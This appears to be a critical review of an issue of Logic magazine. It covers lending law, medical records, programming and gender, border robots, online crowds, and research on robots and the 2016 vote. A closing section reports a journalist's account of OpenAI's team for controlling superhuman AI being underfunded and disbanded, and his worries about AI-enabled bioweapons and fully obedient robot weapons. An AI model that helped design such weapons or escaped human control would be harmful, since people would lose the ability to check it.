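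Mortgage borrowers have more protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed removing its own rules on such claims, but an agency can't overturn the court's decision. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. Student loan refinancing, the business for which the interview mentioned SoFi and Earnest, also usually falls outside the Fair Housing Act.

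State law still applies to these lenders. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. The association says the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Coots and colleagues found a similar conflict in their audit, where the most direct way to correct the disparities was illegal. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

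## Did the issue treat AI as a matter of labor, capital and power?

The issue treated technology as a matter of labor, capital and power, but little of that technology was AI. The three essays that deal most closely with work and money are about medical records, web programming and robots that border agents steer with a joystick. Logic's store page mentions AI only in its summary of the interview, and AI is mostly absent from the other texts. The main exception is Tim Hwang's essay on online crowds, in which he blames automated news feeds for part of the crowd's failure.

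### Doctors as data entry clerks

*Dr. Robot*, by Amenta, a health policy researcher in San Francisco, is about the electronic medical record rather than robots. Doctors use this software to describe their patients and treatments, and Amenta thought it was turning medicine into factory work.

He argues that developers of such a tool decide in advance what information people will exchange, then offer a fixed set of choices in menus and checkboxes. This suits a patient's pulse, which a doctor can count, better than a patient's pain. Doctors also prize intuition and have never agreed on how to use standard terms. As a result, according to Amenta, data entry could take up two-thirds of a doctor's working day, much of it after the last patient had gone home.

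Amenta defined industrialization as standard tasks, technology that simplifies each task, and cheap labor. A dressmaker who once designed, cut, sewed and sold a dress gives way to several easily replaced workers who each do one part. In medicine, the software divides a doctor's work into routine tasks, which an employer can pass down to nurses and pharmacists. Amenta named the industry selling health software as a winner, citing a forecast that it would reach $308 billion by 2022, and wrote that reform had too many short-term winners for anyone to question it.

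His figure for data entry was plausible. Scientific American's *Can AI Fix Electronic Medical Records?* describes a 2018 poll in which doctors reported spending about half an hour on each patient, more than 60 percent of it on the electronic record. But most doctors still considered electronic records a vast improvement over paper ones.

Amenta's evidence on doctors' mental health is much weaker. He wrote that between 300 and 400 medical residents (doctors still in training) die by suicide every year, but that is the usual estimate for all American physicians. A study published in 2017 counted 66 suicides among residents from 2000 through 2014. Residents also work very long hours under close scrutiny, so their depression rates can't show how much harm the software does. In its summary, the publisher repeats the weakest part of the essay by blaming software for making doctors "suicidally depressed."

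AI appears only near the end, as something Amenta hoped would help. He expected language software to let doctors record notes in their own words, and IBM's Watson to search medical research for them. AI "scribes" now listen to an appointment and draft the note. In a randomized trial that Paul Lukac and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025, 238 doctors at UCLA used one of two scribes or neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, a small improvement on the problem Amenta described. The other made no significant difference. Who benefits is still an open question, since a clinic can use the saved time to send doctors home earlier or to book more patients.

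Amenta mostly took the doctors' side. But he admitted that doctors in the past were overwhelmingly white and male, with little public accountability, and that patient groups were among those asking for better records. It may have been right to take some autonomy away from doctors.

### How programmers protect their status

In *JavaScript is for Girls*, Posner, who taught at UCLA, was more suspicious of professions that protect their status. She had noticed that certain programming jobs seemed to lose prestige as women took them.

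Front-end developers build what a visitor sees in a web browser, and back-end developers write the programs that run behind it. Developers told Posner that the industry treats only the back end as real engineering and often typecasts women as front-end workers. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who had worked on the web since 1993, recalled that for roughly the first ten years everyone did both. By the late 2000s, people with computer science degrees, usually men, were taking the back-end jobs, while self-taught coders and designers took the front-end ones.

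Posner's explanation was that beginners often learn front-end work first because anyone can inspect the code of a web page. Front-end workers are therefore less scarce, and their jobs are less prestigious and easier for women to get. Employers then see so many women in these jobs and conclude that women have a natural talent for them.

She supported the argument with the history of programming. Women did much of the early work, and men displaced them as programming became more important to governments and companies. The historian Mar Hicks found several cases in Britain in which women trained the men who replaced them. In the United States, according to the historian Nathan Ensmenger, employers looked for introverted chess players, although there was very little evidence that such people made better programmers.

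Hicks also concluded that if all the graduates of coding camps for women succeeded, they would flood the market and lower the value of the profession. The camps therefore can't fix the problem just by supplying more qualified women. This argument assumes that demand for programmers would not grow just as fast, an assumption Posner did not examine.

Her evidence about the present was weaker, as she acknowledged. She cited a 2016 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which front-end jobs were among the most common titles for women, but noted that the survey had problems. She also cited a pay gap of about $30,000 between front-end developers and back-end workers, such as those who run a company's servers. That figure isn't adjusted for experience or job difficulty. Her interviews are better evidence of how developers rank one another than of how much the ranking lowers women's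 pay.

The publisher's summary says that men "are finding new ways to protect their status," which suggests a deliberate effort, but Posner thought much of the steering was probably unconscious. Posner's essay does not discuss AI, but it is the issue's best account of how a labor market can determine which technical skills count as intelligence.

### Robots and money at the border

*Building the Virtual Wall*, by Llamas-Rodriguez, described small tracked robots that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sends into smuggling tunnels under the Mexican border. Each carries a camera and two flashlights, uses lasers to help navigate, and trails a cable back to an agent with a joystick. The robots are automated in a loose sense, and nothing in the essay suggests that they learn from data.

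Llamas-Rodriguez found that the robots had changed the agents' work very little, although journalists and manufacturers had promised that the machines would defeat the smugglers. Agents still learned of tunnels from informants and local residents, and at least one agent had to crawl inside to certify that a tunnel crossed the border. The robots went in first to check for people and weak walls, which made the job safer. He added that the tunnels mattered less than their fame suggested, because most drugs entered the country through official crossings, in cars, ships and planes.

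He then asked why the funding continued. According to Llamas-Rodriguez, the 2016 defense authorization set aside about $120 million for research on tunnel detection, and the main beneficiary was the Israeli military, a partner in the project. He also wrote that government inspectors had found a CBP drone program unproven despite a $443 million investment. He misread the inspectors' report. CBP planned to spend the $443 million on expanding the program, and the inspectors recommended spending it on something else. But the inspectors did find that the agency had not shown the drones to be effective, which supports his broader point.

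The publisher's summary calls border automation "a lucrative opportunity for defense contractors," but the essay says little about the contractors and gives no contract values or company profits. Llamas-Rodriguez was more interested in why border machines appeal so much to the public. He thought their apparent precision hid the harm that border policing does to the region's people and land.

Congress has since provided far more money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology, which includes scanners at official crossings and new aircraft as well as surveillance. The act forbids CBP to spend the money on surveillance towers along the land borders unless it has tested them and accepted that they can work autonomously. It defines autonomy by reference to AI and similar methods that detect and track things without continuous human control. So the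 essay's subject is now AI, though it mostly wasn't in 2017.

### Crowds, brain scanners and therapists

Hwang's "The Madness of the Crowd," which is preserved in the Hugging Face data set of Logic's articles, has more to do with machine learning than the other essays. Hwang asked what had happened to the belief, common around 2008, that large groups of people sharing information freely online would find the truth.

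Hwang gave four reasons for the failure. Users faced far more information than they could sift, so platforms began sorting it automatically, as in Facebook's news feed. This moved decisions from the crowd to whoever controlled the platform. The crowd was also less diverse than the theory required, partly because harassment drove people away. False stories were easier to share than to check, as when Reddit users identified the wrong suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing. Exposing wrongdoing often changed nothing, even when people had filmed police violence on their phones.

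The first reason is an argument about AI and power, because software that ranks posts by predicting clicks is machine learning. Hwang did not explain how the ranking worked or made money, but he quoted technology writer Anil Dash's complaint that the industry had given up the web's values for outsized financial returns. Hwang thought the crowd could still work if people designed platforms to protect it, and he pointed to Wikipedia as proof that the original hope was not entirely foolish.

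Ava Kofman's "The Story of a New Brain" is about human intelligence. She spent a week meditating with the Muse, a headband that measures electrical activity in the brain and plays birdsong when the wearer is supposedly calm. It gave her 602 "calm points" after a session in which she had not felt calm. The headband's software interprets brain signals, but she did not write about it as AI. She doubted that it could reliably tell a relaxed mind from a furrowed brow.

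Her economic argument took up only a few sentences. She thought brain training made health a personal responsibility and ignored its economic and environmental causes. She also wrote that preventive care for the few who could afford it was subsidized by the data of the many. That point is missing from the edited reprint, Real Life's *The Story of a New Brain*, which ends instead with a joke about Silicon Valley: "Know thyself, and know your data knows better."

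In Logic's *From Tinder to Transference*, four therapists discuss text messages, video calls and social media. None mentions AI or asks who owns or profits from the platforms. One of the therapists, Carlene MacMillan, thinks parents blame technology too readily. In her experience, teenagers who get into serious trouble online usually have problems elsewhere too.

### Did automation help to create Trump's base?

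The boldest claim about labor is in the opening letter. Fingal and colleagues wrote that "social dislocations caused by automation helped create [Trump's] base," but offered no evidence. Economists have since tested a version of this claim.

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) measured how much robot use grew in 722 local labor markets between 2011 and 2015. They had only national robot counts, for 19 industries, so they multiplied each industry's increase in robots per thousand workers by its share of local workers, then added up the results. For example, if carmakers nationally added five robots per thousand workers, and a fifth of an area's workers were in carmaking, that industry would add one robot per thousand workers to the area's total.

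They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties. Without controls for other factors, each extra point was associated with a Republican gain of about 2.0 percentage points. That figure fell to about 0.5 points when they controlled for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other influences and compared counties only with others in the same state.

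A local shock, such as a factory's decline, could still have affected both robots and votes, so Frey and colleagues recalculated the scores using each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the campaign. This raised the estimate to about 1.3 points. A further version based on robot adoption in Europe gave 6.8 points with all the controls, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

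The researchers used the 1.3-point estimate to calculate what would have happened with fewer robots. If exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. If it had grown 95 percent less, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency with 278 electoral votes to Trump's 260.

That result is very fragile because Clinton's hypothetical lead in Pennsylvania is only 0.01 percent of the vote. If the true effect of robots were a tenth smaller than estimated, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania and won with 280 electoral votes even with no growth in robot use. With the earlier estimate of 0.5 points, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so many influences could have been decisive. Frey and colleagues advised caution about the exercise.

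The letter made a more modest claim, which other research supports. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that robots reduced both employment and wages in the places most exposed to them. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Before 1990, the most exposed areas had not followed different trends from other areas. Daron Acemoglu also told the New York Times, as quoted by MIT News, that the swing to Republicans between 2008 and 2016 was considerably stronger in the areas most affected by robots. He saw little such effect in earlier presidential elections.

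All of this evidence is about places, so it can't show that the people who lost work were the ones who switched to Trump. The political scientist Diana Mutz followed individual voters from 2012 to 2016 and reported in 2018 that changes in their finances had little to do with whether they switched. She thought that perceived threats to white Americans' status and to their country's standing in the world explained more. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed her data and argued that the data could not separate the two explanations. Mutz did not test the effect of robots specifically, and a town's decline can worry people who still have jobs, so her findings weaken the letter's claim without refuting it.

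The robot studies also leave out software, as Frey and colleagues acknowledged. They cover welding and packing machines, so they provide little evidence of AI's effect on voters. The editors were probably right that automation helped Trump, but they did not yet have good evidence of how much.

### Who gains, who pays and what the machine can do

It makes sense to ask about money and power because they often determine which technology gets built and how carefully. Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, argued in the magazine's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that a company wants to keep the benefits of its product and push the risks and costs onto everyone else, as a polluter does. Readers can look for this by asking the manifesto's questions about whom a tool enriches and impoverishes.

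His guest, the journalist Garrison Lovely, gave an example from AI itself. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power at the time. The company disbanded the team about a year later. Lovely said that the team had reportedly never received the promised share, and that one of its leaders complained on leaving that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. A reader who knew about the competition for customers might have expected this, but would have had trouble predicting it from the algorithms alone.

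Henry Farrell and colleagues argued for the social view differently in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), comparing large models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Amenta's medical record fits that description well, since it turns a doctor's knowledge of a patient into categories that an insurer or a hospital manager can act on. This changes the doctor's job whether or not anyone considers the software intelligent.

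Lovely, who is on the left and shared many of Logic's concerns, also raised the most serious objection. He said that people who expect AI to stay limited worry about bias, surveillance and the automation of particular jobs. He agreed that those problems are real, but argued that if AI keeps improving, it could give a million people the skills to make a biological weapon, or speed up research so much that nobody can keep pace. Who owns the system matters less to a victim of such a weapon than whether the system can help design one. He also thought that competition in general, including between governments, was the deeper cause of the danger, so removing the profit motive would not be enough.

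This objection applies to most of the issue. The essayists usually show that a product, such as a tunnel robot, a brain scanner or a medical record, doesn't do what its sellers promise. The criticism was fair, but it gives readers little practice in thinking about machines that work. The border essay is a partial exception, because Llamas-Rodriguez warned at the end that tunnel robots might become "literal fighting machines."

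Lovely's example of autonomous weapons shows why a critic of power should care about what machines can do. He told Current Affairs that authoritarian governments sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and that robots that always obey would remove that check. A robot that needs an agent with a joystick would not remove it, because the agent could still refuse.
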